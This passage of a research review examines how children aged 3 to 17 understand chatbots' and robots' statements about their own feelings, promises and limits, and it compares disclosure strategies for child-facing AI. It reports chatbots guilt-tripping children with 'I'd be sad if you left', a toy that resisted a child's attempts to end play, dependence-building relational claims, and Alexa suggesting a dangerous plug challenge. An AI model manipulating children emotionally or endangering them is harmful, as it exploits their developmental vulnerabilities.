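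Jokes and sarcasm are harder still, because a child has to work out whether the speaker wants the listener to believe a false statement, as a liar does, or to see that it is false. This is close to understanding beliefs about beliefs, which most children learn to do between 6 and 8. Ellen Winner and Susan Leekam found in 1991 that children who could work out this intention were better at telling irony from deception. Many children begin to recognise sarcasm at around 6, and they keep improving for years.

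A chatbot gives children fewer cues than a person does about whether a statement is meant literally. An uncle who says "I'll eat you up" grins and tickles the child, and has said it before. If a chatbot in a plush rocket jokes that it will be lost in space forever when the child goes to bed, a 5-year-old has only the words and a cheerful voice to judge by, and may well take the joke literally.

### Harm by accident and harm on purpose

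Piaget also asked children to judge characters who broke things by accident. In a typical version of his task, described in *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, one character means well but breaks 15 cups, and another is up to no good and breaks one. Children of 6 or 7 thought the first character was naughtier, while older children thought the second was.

Cushman and colleagues studied this change with 293 children aged 4 to 8 at a science museum in Boston. Each child heard one story about an accident and one about a failed attempt to do harm. In one pair, Jack throws a ball towards the box where it belongs and breaks his mother's mirror, while Cliff throws a ball at the mirror but it lands in the box. After each story, the researchers checked that the child knew what the character had wanted and what had happened. They then asked whether the character should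 be punished and whether he was a "bad, naughty boy". They excluded answers about any story the child had misunderstood, which removed 28% of the 4-year-olds' answers and a far smaller share at other ages.

The 4-year-olds condemned the accidents more often (59%) than the failed attempts (45%). Between ages 4 and 8, condemnation of accidents fell by about 40 percentage points and condemnation of failed attempts rose by about 20. But even the 4-year-olds took some account of intention. In the preliminary check, they condemned deliberate, successful harm 90% of the time, compared with 59% for accidents.

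As children grew older, their judgments about naughtiness and punishment began to differ. Across all ages and stories, 31% called the character in the accident story naughty, but 44% would punish him. For failed attempts, 75% called him naughty and 59% would punish him. The 4-year-olds showed no such difference. Cushman and colleagues conclude that children first learn to judge wrongness by intention and then adjust their ideas about punishment to match. So an 8-year-old may accept that a machine meant no harm and still want someone to take it away.

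Which judgments changed with age depended on the order of the stories. Only judgments of accidents changed in answers to the first story, and only judgments of failed attempts in answers to the second. Children also show understanding earlier when the task is simpler. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* reports that children can tell deliberate from accidental harm between 3 and 5 if the intention is explicit and the damage doesn't dominate the story. *The Development of Intention-Based Morality* notes that a focus on outcomes is only one possible explanation of young children's answers, and also examines the effect of negligence. A child who condemns an accident may think the person was careless, for example by throwing balls near a mirror.

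The statement "AI like me can make mistakes that hurt people" presents the harm as accidental. Most 8-year-olds will blame the AI less for that reason, but a 4-year-old will make less allowance for it. A careful child of any age could still object that something that knows it makes dangerous mistakes should stop.

### The robot and the closet

*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) is the closest study of a machine that talks about its own feelings. In it, 90 American children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which showed them a coral reef aquarium, complimented their shoes, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. A second experimenter then interrupted Robovie's turn in the game and said it had to go into the closet.

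Robovie objected that this wasn't fair. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and "It doesn't matter to you." Robovie said that it did matter and that her words hurt its feelings. As she led it away by the arm, it said it was scared: "It's dark in there, and I'll be all by myself." A hidden operator controlled Robovie throughout. When the researchers later suggested this to the children, 81% rejected the idea.

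Almost none of the children protested at the time. More than half looked at the first experimenter, but only 3% said more than a word or two. The children explained what they thought in a 50-minute interview afterward.

| Question, and the answer counted | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Robovie have feelings? (yes) | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Can Robovie be sad? (yes) | 70% | 73% | 46% |
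| If it said "I'm sad", would you need to comfort it? (yes) | 83% | 93% | 67% |
| Could you trust it with a secret? (yes) | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Can it be your friend? (yes) | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| Was it all right to put it in the closet? (no) | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| Was it unfair to stop its turn? (yes) | 90% | 100% | 73% |

The 9- and 12-year-olds gave similar answers. The 15-year-olds were more sceptical, but more than four in ten of them still said the robot had feelings. In another study, adults who rated a pictured robot attributed almost no feelings to it, so a guess based on those adults could greatly underestimate how readily teenagers attribute feelings to a machine that talks about being hurt and afraid.

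The children judged Robovie differently from both a person and a broom. Nearly all (98%) said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet, 54% said the same of Robovie, and all of them said a broom could go in. Only 14% thought nobody could own Robovie. When asked whether it was alive, 38% wouldn't say yes or no, and one child described it as "half living, half not".

The children also heard an adult say that being in the closet didn't matter to Robovie, and heard Robovie say that it did. About two thirds of the 9- and 12-year-olds said that the robot had feelings. For most of them, then, one flat denial from an adult didn't outweigh the robot's behavior. A denial might be more persuasive in other circumstances, because this adult was brusque and the children had just spent a pleasant 15 minutes with Robovie.

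Every child met the same talkative robot, so the study can't show how much the robot's words contributed. To measure that, Kahn and colleagues would have needed a second group in which an equally friendly Robovie went into the closet without complaint.

The children might also have been playing along. The psychologist Herbert Clark had argued that people treat robots as characters, like those in a play. Kahn and colleagues reply that the children kept to their views through a long interview with challenging questions. They also cite a study in which Rachel Severson asked 7- and 10-year-olds whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. Children who had attributed feelings to a stuffed dog said they were pretending, but those who had attributed feelings to the dinosaur said they weren't.

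### Could the robot have done otherwise?

A promise reassures only if the speaker can keep it and will choose to. Flanagan, Rottman and Howard tested what 32 American children aged 5 to 7 expect of a robot's abilities and choices. Half of the study featured a boy called Billy, who always played science games because his parents were scientists. The other half featured a toy robot, also called Robovie but only 35 cm tall, that was programmed to play science games. The children watched videos and predicted whether Billy or the robot would now play a science game or a history game.

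1. With nothing in the way, nearly all the children expected both to play the science game.
2. When the science game was broken, nearly all expected both to switch to history.
3. When the science game would hurt another player's feelings, they expected Billy to switch. For the robot, their predictions were split about evenly.

The researchers also asked whether the boy or the robot "chose to" or "had to" play the game, and the answers hardly differed between the two. *Constrained Choice* (2021), a later version of the study, added adults. In stories without a moral element, adults thought the boy had more freedom than the robot, while children thought the two were about equally free. When someone could get hurt, both age groups thought the robot was less free than the boy.

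Most children interviewed about Alexa said that it could have chosen not to make someone cry. A child may think that a machine is able to avoid hurting someone and still doubt that it will. If so, some 5- to 7-year-olds may cling to the statement "I promise I'll never hurt you" because they have that doubt.

Flanagan and Kushnir describe a study in which children aged 4 to 11 learned that someone had programmed a machine for a task, such as answering science questions. When asked whether it could choose to do something else, such as answer history questions, children aged 4 to 7 were more likely to say yes than those aged 8 to 11. Adults take "I'm a computer program" to mean that the speaker has no will of its own, but many younger children apparently don't.

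### Children and a toy called evil

*Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the eight children aged 6 to 11 in the University of Washington study tested what Curio's plush toys said about themselves. These toys run on current language models, so the study is closer to today's products than any of the robot experiments are. But it is very small, and the children were in a playful group with adults present.

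One boy, whom the researchers call Logan, announced that the toy was evil. When he asked the toy if it was, it said no and that it was fun. Logan then asked, "Is that what an evil person would say?" The toy answered, "You got me there." Logan had noticed that a good speaker and a bad one would both deny being evil, so he couldn't learn anything from the denial. The same reasoning applies to "I promise I'll never hurt you", but a joke among friends doesn't show that he would reason this way alone at bedtime.

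The children also completed comic strips about things that might go wrong. In one, a toy repeats a child's secret in front of the family. A boy, Elias, drew himself confronting the toy and then throwing it in the bin. A girl, Ivy, wanted an apology, and planned to leave the toy alone in the playroom and tell it no more secrets. Both children treated the toy as obliged to keep the secret, even without hearing it say "I promise", and judged it by what it did.

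In another strip, the toy has forgotten the child's friends and asks for $4.99 a month to extend its memory. One girl responded by haggling with the toy, as if it set the price. A child who thinks this way will also assume that any promise comes from the toy, not the company.

Children don't always respond warmly to a machine's warm statements. Several children were hostile to the toys as well as curious about them. They called the toys ugly and dumb, joked about throwing them in the ocean, and "punished" one in a drawing because it did not listen. In 12 of the 35 studies that Jayathilake and Ma reviewed, children similarly moved between treating a chatbot as a peer who deserved respect and as an object to push around.

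### The five sentences at four ages

The table gives the likely reading of each sentence, then the misreading to watch for. Entries marked "Machines" are based on children's relevant answers about a robot, voice assistant or chatbot, though not about the exact sentence listed. Those marked "Human speakers" are inferred from studies of people, and those marked "No evidence" are guesses.

| Sentence | 3–5 | 6–8 | 9–12 | 13–17 |
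|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "I want to help you." | It is good and will help. Misreading: it can't do anything else. *Human speakers* | It means to help. Misreading: whatever it suggests must be good for me. *Human speakers* | Its job is to help. Misreading: it cares how things turn out for me. *No evidence* | A polite offer. Misreading: nobody gains from my using it. *No evidence* |
| 2. "I'd be sad if you left." | It will be sad. Misreading: I have to stay. *Human speakers* | It will be sad, or it is pretending. Misreading: leaving is unkind. *Human speakers* | It may well be sad. Misreading: I have to comfort it. *Machines* | It may not really be sad. Misreading: I should comfort it anyway. *Machines* |
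| 3. "I promise I'll never hurt you." | It won't hurt me. Misreading: it can't. *Human speakers* | It has given its word. Misreading: so nothing bad can happen. *Human speakers* | It has taken on a duty. Misreading: the machine itself can make sure of this. *Human speakers* | A promise, which someone could break. Misreading: somebody has checked that it's safe. *Human speakers* |
| 4. "I'm a computer program and I don't have feelings." | Perhaps only that it is a kind of machine. Misreading: it can still be sad. *Machines* | People made it. Misreading: it can still choose to ignore its program. *Machines* | Its program limits it. Misreading: it has feelings anyway, because it acts that way. *Machines* | It is software. Misreading: so nothing it says can affect me. *No evidence* |
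| 5. "AI like me can make mistakes that hurt people." | It hurts people. Misreading: it is naughty, or it will hurt me. *Human speakers* | It can hurt people by accident. Misreading: it has already done so. *Human speakers* | Its answers can be wrong. Misreading: this is only about homework. *No evidence* | A standard warning. Misreading: it applies to other people. *No evidence* |

#### A young child who thinks she has to stay

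A chatbot that says "I'd be sad if you left" could put pressure on a 4-year-old. Children usually learn at about six that someone can smile while feeling sad. Before then, a child has little reason to suspect that a speaker is showing a feeling it doesn't have. She may also believe that people have to follow moral rules, and one of the first rules adults teach is not to make others sad. This suggests that she could hear the sentence as "you mustn't go" and feel she has done something wrong when her father carries her away for a bath.

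The figures for older children are similar. More than 80% of the 9-year-olds in the closet study said they would need to comfort Robovie if it said it was sad. No 4-year-olds took part, and they might just wander off, as they often do when a real friend is sad. A child who feels responsible for a person's sadness can see that person cheer up, but she never gets that relief from a toy that says it is sad every evening.

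Some toys are also hard to leave for practical reasons. Curio's toys stopped on the command "go to sleep". Elias tried "Go to bed" and then "can you go to bed for like two seconds", but the toy kept offering activities until an adult helped. He was irritated rather than sorry for the toy, which shows that a child can have trouble leaving even without feeling sympathy. A younger child who can't find the right words and has also heard that the toy would be sad has two obstacles to leaving.

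#### A child who hears a threat

An adult hears "AI like me can make mistakes that hurt people" as a modest warning, because "mistakes" signals that the harm would be accidental. Four-year-olds give much less weight to whether harm was accidental than 8-year-olds do, so a 4-year-old may take away only "me" and "hurt people".

The word "can" is also difficult because it may mean either that something is possible or that someone is able to do it, as in "I can swim". A child who takes it in the second sense hears a toy say that it is able to hurt people. The 3-year-olds in the box game knew that "might" is weaker than "will", so young children understand some words for uncertainty, but the game didn't test "can".

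To hear the sentence as a threat, a child must also think that the toy wants to do harm. Some 4-year-olds resist that idea even about a boy who aims at a mirror. A young child seems more likely to become uneasy about the toy than to think it is threatening her. The risk is probably greatest if she is already frightened of the toy or hears the sentence just after something has gone wrong.

The Uppsala study found that by age eight, nearly all children accept that AI makes mistakes. They are likely to interpret this too narrowly, whereas a 4-year-old is likely to do the reverse. Eight-year-olds have mostly seen mistakes in facts and sums, so they may not realize that an AI's advice about jumping off a roof could also be wrong.

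#### A child who doesn't take in the denial

Telling the youngest children "I'm a computer program and I don't have feelings" may have very little effect. Jayathilake and Ma found that children who recognised a chatbot's disclaimers about its limits were in Piaget's concrete and formal operational stages, which begin at about seven. Younger children in the studies they reviewed didn't show this recognition. The youngest may not have worked out whether the machine is alive. Okanda, Taniguchi and colleagues, in *Preschoolers' and Adults' Animism Tendencies Toward a Humanoid Robot*, found that 3-year-olds attributed biological properties to a robot.

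Between about 6 and 8, a child may accept the first half of the sentence, that the toy is a program, and still think that programs have wishes. The second half at least uses words a 6-year-old knows to describe what the toy lacks. If the toy then giggles and says it missed her, she has to decide which statement to believe, and the closet study suggests that behaviour can outweigh a flat denial.

#### An adolescent who knows and is moved anyway

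Among the 15-year-olds who met Robovie, 46% said that it could be sad, but 67% said that they would need to comfort it if it said it was sad. So at least roughly a fifth felt that they should comfort the robot but didn't say that it could be sad. This is the study's best evidence that a teenager's beliefs about a machine don't determine how it affects them.

It isn't foolish to be moved by a chatbot while knowing that it is software. Adults cry at films, and they don't stop when someone points out that the heroine is an actor. Clark's idea of robots as characters fits this case rather well, though it doesn't explain the younger children's answers. Unlike a film, however, a companion chatbot can call a user by name, reply to what she said about her day and ask her to stay. A 15-year-old messaging one at midnight can sincerely say that it is software and still put off going to sleep because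 it has just told her how much it cares.

The comfort question was hypothetical, and the children had met a moving robot that asked for hugs. A text on a phone may have less effect, or it may have more, because the teenagers spent 15 minutes with Robovie and a teenager may spend months with a chatbot.

### What children fear about AI

Small studies give some idea of what frightens children about machines, but not of how many children are frightened. In 2019, Jason Yip and colleagues at the University of Washington worked with children aged 7 to 11 to find out what makes a technology "creepy". The children worried about physical harm and losing people who mattered to them. Machines that deceived them, copied them, behaved unpredictably or took away their control seemed especially creepy.

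The example sentence "AI like me can make mistakes that hurt people" directly mentions the first of these worries. "I promise I'll never hurt you" also mentions it, though only to deny it, and a child who had never thought of her toy as dangerous may start to wonder why it brought the subject up. A toy that says it will be sad without her may touch on the second worry, because this suggests that their bond could be lost.

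Children's age affects which robots they find creepy. Kimberly Brink, Kurt Gray and Henry Wellman showed videos of robots to children and teenagers aged 3 to 18. They reported in 2019 that children older than about nine found a very human-like robot creepier than a mechanical one, but younger children didn't. Younger children also tended to be more comfortable with a robot if it seemed to have a mind, while older ones found such a robot more disturbing. A claim like "I'd be sad if you left" could therefore appeal to a 6-year-old but unsettle a 12-year-old.

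Children in studies of current chatbots and toys have seldom been scared. Most children who told stories with the red panda reported almost no fear. In the Curio sessions, Logan found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12", and Aayushi Dangol told UW News that the mixture of plush toy and intelligence was "both interesting and disturbing for the kids". These children had adults beside them and could go home afterwards. A child alone in a dark bedroom may react quite differently to a toy that starts talking unprompted.

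## Choosing what a chatbot should tell children about itself

A company that stops its chatbot from saying "I'd be sad if you left" still has to decide how the chatbot should answer when a child asks, "Will you miss me?" It has five main options and can combine them.

| Choice | A possible answer to "Will you miss me?" |
|---|---|
| Say nothing about itself | "Bye! Have fun at the park." |
| Say that it is an AI | "I'm an AI, not a person." |
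| Say what it lacks | "No. I can't miss anyone while you're gone." |
| Say who made and controls it | "A company made me and decides how I talk." |
| Speak as a friend | "Of course I will! You're my best friend." |

Disclosure means telling users that they are talking to an AI, or telling them what the AI lacks. The most useful experiments on disclosure to children come from the University of Amsterdam, where researchers tested different kinds of explanation with nearly 900 children aged 7 to 10. All of these experiments used a social robot rather than a chatbot.

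### Explaining what a machine lacks

In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020), 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 each spent about 12 minutes with the humanoid robot Nao, which made small talk, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter sat beside the child and interrupted 14 times. She told half of the children that robots lack intelligence, self-awareness, emotions, an identity of their own and any grasp of what other people think. The other half heard equally long remarks about topics such as football and fairy tales. Nao said the same things to every child and never claimed to have human capacities.

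The explanations were concrete. When the robot Nao asked the child's favourite colour, the experimenter said that robots don't have favourite things. After a game, she said that Nao doesn't care if it loses. Later she turned Nao round, and it kept talking with its back to the child.

The children then answered a questionnaire, with ratings from 1 to 5.

| What the children rated | Heard unrelated facts | Heard what Nao lacks |
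|---|---|---|
| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Nao thinks, chooses and has emotions | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| Nao is like a person, and not fake or a machine | 3.53 | 2.22 |
| Nao is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| It felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| Trust in Nao | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Closeness to Nao | 3.89 | 3.75 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for closeness. The largest drop, for thinking, choosing and emotions, may have occurred partly because the children remembered what an adult had just told them. But they also saw Nao as less human on questions that didn't repeat the experimenter's words so closely. On a scale from 1 (human) to 9 (machine), the children who heard the explanations placed Nao at 6.00 on average, only one point nearer to the machine than the other children did.

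The trust questions were about whether Nao was honest and could keep a secret, so they measured trust in its goodwill. This trust fell but stayed fairly high. Van Straten and colleagues point out that children of this age also feel close to pets, television characters and imaginary friends. They may not need to think that something is human, or even alive, to enjoy its company.

The group that heard unrelated facts also provides the best evidence on what children assume when they are told nothing about whether a robot has a mind. Nao made no claims about having a mind, and nobody told these children that it lacked one, yet they still tended to credit it with thoughts and emotions. Saying nothing on the subject avoids a false statement but leaves children with their own guesses.

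Most children at home have no experimenter to explain the machine to them, so the explanation has to come from the machine. In an experiment reported in *Transparent robots* (2023), a robot told some of the 276 children, aged 8 to 10, that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. Those children trusted the robot less and felt less close to it than the others did. The statistics are consistent with the explanation making the robot seem less human, which then lowered both trust and closeness. Seeing the robot as less similar to themselves seemed to lower only closeness.

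It isn't clear why closeness fell in this experiment and not in the earlier one. This experiment included nearly twice as many children, so the researchers could have detected a smaller drop. Who tells the child may also matter. A child who has been playing happily with a robot might take "I don't have feelings" to mean "I don't like you" when the robot says it, but treat the same fact as information when it comes from an adult.

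Trust also fell in the second experiment, where the robot itself volunteered its limits. This casts doubt on Van Straten and colleagues' suggestion that trust fell in the first because the children might have thought Nao was hiding its limits, which only the experimenter mentioned. A simpler explanation is that a child who learns that a robot doesn't want anything has less reason to think it means well. If so, the lower trust is more accurate, and a company shouldn't treat it as a fault in the wording.

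### Why explaining the machinery did less

Three earlier studies had suggested that disclosure hardly affects children. In one, children played with a robot, and then researchers explained its technology and let them control it, but the children's sense of companionship didn't change. In another, children watched someone program a robot and still said it had feelings and free will.

In the third, *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent* (2016), Kory Westlund and colleagues compared introducing a robot as a friend with introducing it as a machine. They expected children to look at the robot more, laugh more and treat it more politely when it was introduced as a friend. According to van Straten and colleagues, the introduction made only subtle differences to where the children looked, and none to their smiling, speech or courtesy. It also made no difference to whether the children thought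 the robot was alive or could think and feel.

Van Straten and colleagues think these studies gave children the wrong kind of information. The studies mainly explained that the robot was a machine and how it worked, but a child can accept all of that and still believe the machine has feelings. The 2020 experiment contradicted that belief directly. The earlier studies also used different measures. One used group discussions, one used open questions and one offered only "yes" or "no", so each could have missed a change from "definitely" to "a bit".

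A chatbot that says only "I'm an AI" tells children that they aren't talking to a person, but not whether it cares about them. Most of the Scottish children knew that Alexa was artificial intelligence, but many thought it might have feelings anyway. The label is still worth giving, because children in the SmartBot study couldn't tell a machine's writing from a person's.

A company can't copy the experimenter's script from 2020 unchanged, because parts of it would be false for a chatbot. She told children that robots can only say what someone has put in their computer beforehand. To demonstrate this, she had the child answer "pizza" when Nao was programmed to handle only "fries" or "pancakes", and Nao couldn't respond properly. A current chatbot composes new sentences and would respond properly to "pizza". A nine-year-old who tried this test at home would conclude that the explanation was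 wrong, and might stop believing the true parts as well.

### Saying who made and controls it

In a Wizard of Oz experiment, a hidden person operates a machine. *The wizard and I* (2022) reports a version in which some of the children knew about the operator. Each of the 168 children, aged 7 to 10, met a Nao robot once. The robot described itself to half of the children who knew about the operator and half of those who didn't.

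Children who knew that a person was operating the robot thought it was less independent and less human. When the robot described itself, children saw it as less like themselves. Neither kind of information changed how alive the robot seemed, how close the children felt to it or how much they trusted it.

Knowing about an operator can have the opposite effect. *Anthropomorphism of Robots* reports that people rated a remote-controlled robot as more human-like, friendlier and more caring than one that supposedly acted by itself. They were probably judging the person controlling it. Nobody types a chatbot's replies, so saying "People control me" could encourage a child to picture an employee listening in, as some of the Scottish children already did with Alexa. "A company made me and decides how I work" is more accurate.

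The main reason to mention the company behind a chatbot is that children under about 11 rarely think of it on their own. None of these experiments told children that a company earns money when they keep talking to its chatbot, so the effect of telling them is unknown. It might make a 12-year-old more careful, but it would probably mean little to a 4-year-old.

### Speaking as a friend

Friends confide in each other, so a designer might expect children to grow fond of a robot that confides in them. *On sharing and caring* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 293 children aged 7 to 10 at a science museum in Amsterdam. Each child spent three or four minutes asking the robot Nao eight set questions, such as how old it was. Nao gave some children plain facts, for example that newer robots would come along. It revealed a weakness to others, such as that the researchers would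 replace it if it began to malfunction, and added phrases like "I usually don't talk about this, but". Nao also asked half of the children in each group some questions in return.

Confiding in the children had no effect on how close they felt to the robot, Nao, or how much they trusted it. It slightly lowered their belief that Nao understood their feelings, from 3.45 to 3.25 out of 5. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that the robot shared too much too soon. Some children also doubted that they were hearing a secret, because so many others were taking part.

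Asking the child questions worked better, raising trust from 3.85 to 4.09 and the belief that Nao understood the child's thoughts from 3.06 to 3.34, although Nao's responses to the answers were deliberately bland. A chatbot can therefore gain some of a child's trust by asking about her favourite sport, without making any claim about itself. Children may still trust a product too much even after a company removes every false statement from it.

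A few minutes with an unfamiliar robot can't show what months of confiding would do, and older children may respond differently. Van Straten and colleagues cite a study in which high-school students trusted a robot more and felt closer to it when it gradually revealed worry, embarrassment and loneliness than when it gave only facts. In another study they cite, children who heard from a robot that it didn't hear well were keener to be friends with robots that can't hear well than children who hadn't been told, so admitting a real limitation can be appealing too.

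#### A relational and a transparent chatbot

The one direct comparison of friendly and plain chatbot styles for young people is *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), which recruited 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Everyone read two short conversations written by GPT-4.5, one in each style, in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. The researchers varied which conversation people read first.

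In the relational version, the chatbot says "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." It also says it is proud of the student and has their back "no matter what happens". In the transparent version, it says that AI doesn't experience feelings, and talks about what many students feel and what research suggests. Both versions encourage the student to speak to the group again.

Of 253 adolescents, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8% preferred the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. A larger share of parents (28.8%) preferred the transparent chatbot, but most (53.4%) chose the relational one for their child. These percentages exclude another 27 adolescents and 16 parents who didn't want to chat with either.

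| Adolescents' average rating, from 1 to 5 | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The researchers describe the two styles as similarly helpful because the difference in helpfulness wasn't statistically significant. But that difference (0.41) was larger than the difference in trust (0.31), which was significant, so it would be risky to assume that teenagers find the plain style just as useful.

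Adolescents who preferred the relational style had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, and reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent style. They also had poorer peer relationships than adolescents who liked both styles. Kim and colleagues conclude that the relational style may appeal most to the adolescents at greatest risk of relying emotionally on a chatbot.

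That seems plausible, but the differences are modest. On the anxiety scale, where 50 is the average for American children, those who preferred the relational style scored 51.3, which is close to average. Those who preferred the transparent style scored below average, at 44.9, but there were only about 35 of them. The study also can't show whether a relational chatbot would make an anxious child more dependent, because nobody in it used one.

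The two conversations differ in several ways at once, which is a bigger problem for anyone choosing wording. The relational chatbot is warm towards the student, makes claims about its own feelings and offers unlimited loyalty. The transparent one does none of this and sounds a little impersonal. It also says that AI "knows" that being ignored can be upsetting, which isn't fully transparent. The study needed a third conversation, in which the chatbot was warm towards the student but made no claims about itself. Adolescents might have liked that chatbot nearly as much as the relational one.

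*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) describes an exercise that separates advice from style. At a two-day workshop, industry teams and child-development experts wrote pairs of replies to a teenager whose best friend gets jealous. In one pair, both replies suggest talking when everyone is calm, but the more intense one adds "I'm here with you" and claims that the chatbot went through the same thing at that age. A content filter would pass both replies, even though the more intense one makes a false claim about the chatbot's past.

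Neugnot-Cerioli treats phrases such as "I'm sad" and "I want to help" as cues that a company can increase or reduce. She also cites a four-week trial with adults in which people who received more relational replies became more attached to the AI and increasingly saw it as a companion and as conscious. If adults respond this way, a company has little reason to expect 13-year-olds to respond differently.

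### Do reminders help or harm?

A single disclosure is easy to forget, so some laws require companion chatbots to repeat it. New York requires this at least every three hours. In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that these reminders could fail or even do harm.

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* argues that people who become attached to chatbots already know that they aren't human. Research on teenagers supports this. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found that knowing a companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) concludes that the important issue is when AI begins to fill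 roles that people used to fill, not whether adolescents mistake it for a person.

Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could also increase their attachment to it. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't tease them or tell the whole school, and confiding makes people feel closer. This is the weaker part of the argument. If users already know they are talking to a chatbot, it isn't obvious why hearing it again would make them confide more, and nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

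Third, someone who feels that a chatbot is their only support may feel more alone when it says it isn't a person. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) described feeling "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be no one else. No reminder prompted that remark, but a badly timed one could bring on the same sadness. Interviewed by Higley (2026) for *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm*, Campos-Castillo warned that reminders might even increase the risk of suicidal thoughts in very vulnerable users. This warning is based on individual cases, not on a trial of reminders.

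One reply is that the objection mainly concerns people who knowingly seek out a chatbot for company. A five-year-old with a talking fox hasn't done that, and may not know what the fox is. In the Amsterdam experiments, even children aged 8 to 10 changed their minds about a machine when someone explained what it lacked, so disclosure can tell them something they didn't know.

Neugnot-Cerioli argues that a one-time disclosure buried in the terms of service isn't enough if the product keeps blurring the line between person and machine. She wants disclosure to be persistent and to come up in context. A chatbot can do this without timed reminders by saying that it is an AI when a child asks whether it is real, invites it to a birthday party or says that the chatbot is the only one who understands.

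Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, and they call for research on when to send them and when to pause them. According to UW-Milwaukee, they expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations. The two sides could therefore agree that a chatbot should explain what it is to children early and calmly, answer their direct questions truthfully every time, and not interrupt a distressed child, who needs help reaching a person, to say "I'm not human".

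The dispute over reminders also changes if the chatbot stops claiming to care, because much of a reminder's purpose is to correct what the chatbot itself has said. When a chatbot tells a child "I missed you so much" and later says "I cannot feel human emotion", the second statement is meant to clear up confusion that the first one created.

### Designing for a child and keeping some warmth

The education researcher Nomisha Kurian has made the best-known case for building conversational AI around children's development. In 2024 she described an "empathy gap", in which a language model can produce caring words without understanding what a child feels or needs. Children are especially vulnerable to it because they are more likely to treat the machine as a confidant and less likely to notice when it has misunderstood. The title of her paper, *"No, Alexa, no!"*, comes from a 2021 incident in which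 Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge involving a live plug to a ten-year-old girl whose mother was in the room.

On this view, safety means more than filtering bad content from a product made for adults. Şahin, in an article for the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence, draws on Kurian's work to suggest adapting replies to a child's age, language and memory. She also suggests reminding children, at reasonable intervals, that they are using a "tool", and notes that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo disagree. "Tool" may be a poor word for the youngest children, who will think of physical tools such as hammers.

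There is also a case for making chatbots warm. Van Straten and colleagues quote two ethicists who argue that a robot can't promote a child's welfare effectively without "some degree of bonding". Şahin suggests that shy children could practise social skills with an AI and become more confident with their peers. Driscoll, Chen and colleagues cite research in which AI reading companions made children more interested in reading (*Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, 2026).

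None of this shows that a chatbot has to claim feelings to be a good teacher. In a field experiment that Neugnot-Cerioli describes, high-school students practised mathematics with a GPT-4 tutor. Those who used an ordinary chatbot interface did worse once they lost access to it. Changing how the tutor taught, so that it gave hints instead of simply handing over answers, largely prevented this.

The two cases are easier to reconcile when a chatbot's warm remarks are about the child. "You kept going when that was hard" is kind and can be true, whereas "I'm so proud of you" adds a claim about the machine. In their red panda chatbot study, Kim and colleagues suggest that clear signals about what a system can't do may correct children's expectations without making them lose interest. This is only a suggestion, and the fall in closeness in the 2023 robot experiment is a reason for caution.

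Driscoll and colleagues showed 24 parents a dozen simulated conversations, and the parents wanted much the same things. They asked for supportive replies suited to the child's age, and they wanted the chatbot to explain its refusals, ask what a child meant, and hand over to a person when necessary. One of the children's questions was "Can I climb on the roof to see the stars better?", and a cheerful "I want to help you" would be a very bad answer to it.

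### The five sentences rewritten

The versions below are true of a typical chatbot, but a company would need to remove any part that isn't true of its own. Nobody has tested these exact sentences. The robot experiments give some direct guidance for ages 7 to 10, as does the comparison of chatbot styles for ages 11 to 15. The wording for younger children is based on how they understand human speakers.

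#### "I want to help you"

| Age | Wording | Gains | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | "Let's try it together." | Makes no claim about a want that a child could hear as a guarantee | "Together" still sounds companionable |
| 6–8 | "I can try to help. A grown-up can help too." | Allows for failure and mentions a person | Is less reassuring |
| 9–12 | "I'm made to help with questions like this, but I can get it wrong." | Replaces a wish with a purpose | Leaves out the company's interests |
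| 13–17 | "I'm built to be useful. The company behind me also benefits when you use me." | Corrects the idea that nobody gains | Sounds blunt, and few companies will like it |

A chatbot should give the version for teenagers when it introduces itself or when someone asks about its motives. If it repeated this version before helping with every piece of homework, teenagers would soon stop reading it.

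#### "I'd be sad if you left"

This sentence should be removed in all its versions and replaced with one that makes it easy for the child to end the conversation. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that chatbots that seem needy can make users feel obliged to tend to them constantly.

| Age | Wording | Gains | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | "Bye-bye! Have a nice bath." | Ends the conversation without guilt | Doesn't correct a child who thinks the toy is lonely |
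| 6–8 | "Bye! I don't get lonely while you're gone." | Relieves a child who feels responsible | May disappoint a child who hoped it would miss her |
| 9–12 | "You can stop any time. I'm a program, so I don't wait for you." | Gives the reason as well as permission | May make the child feel less close to it |
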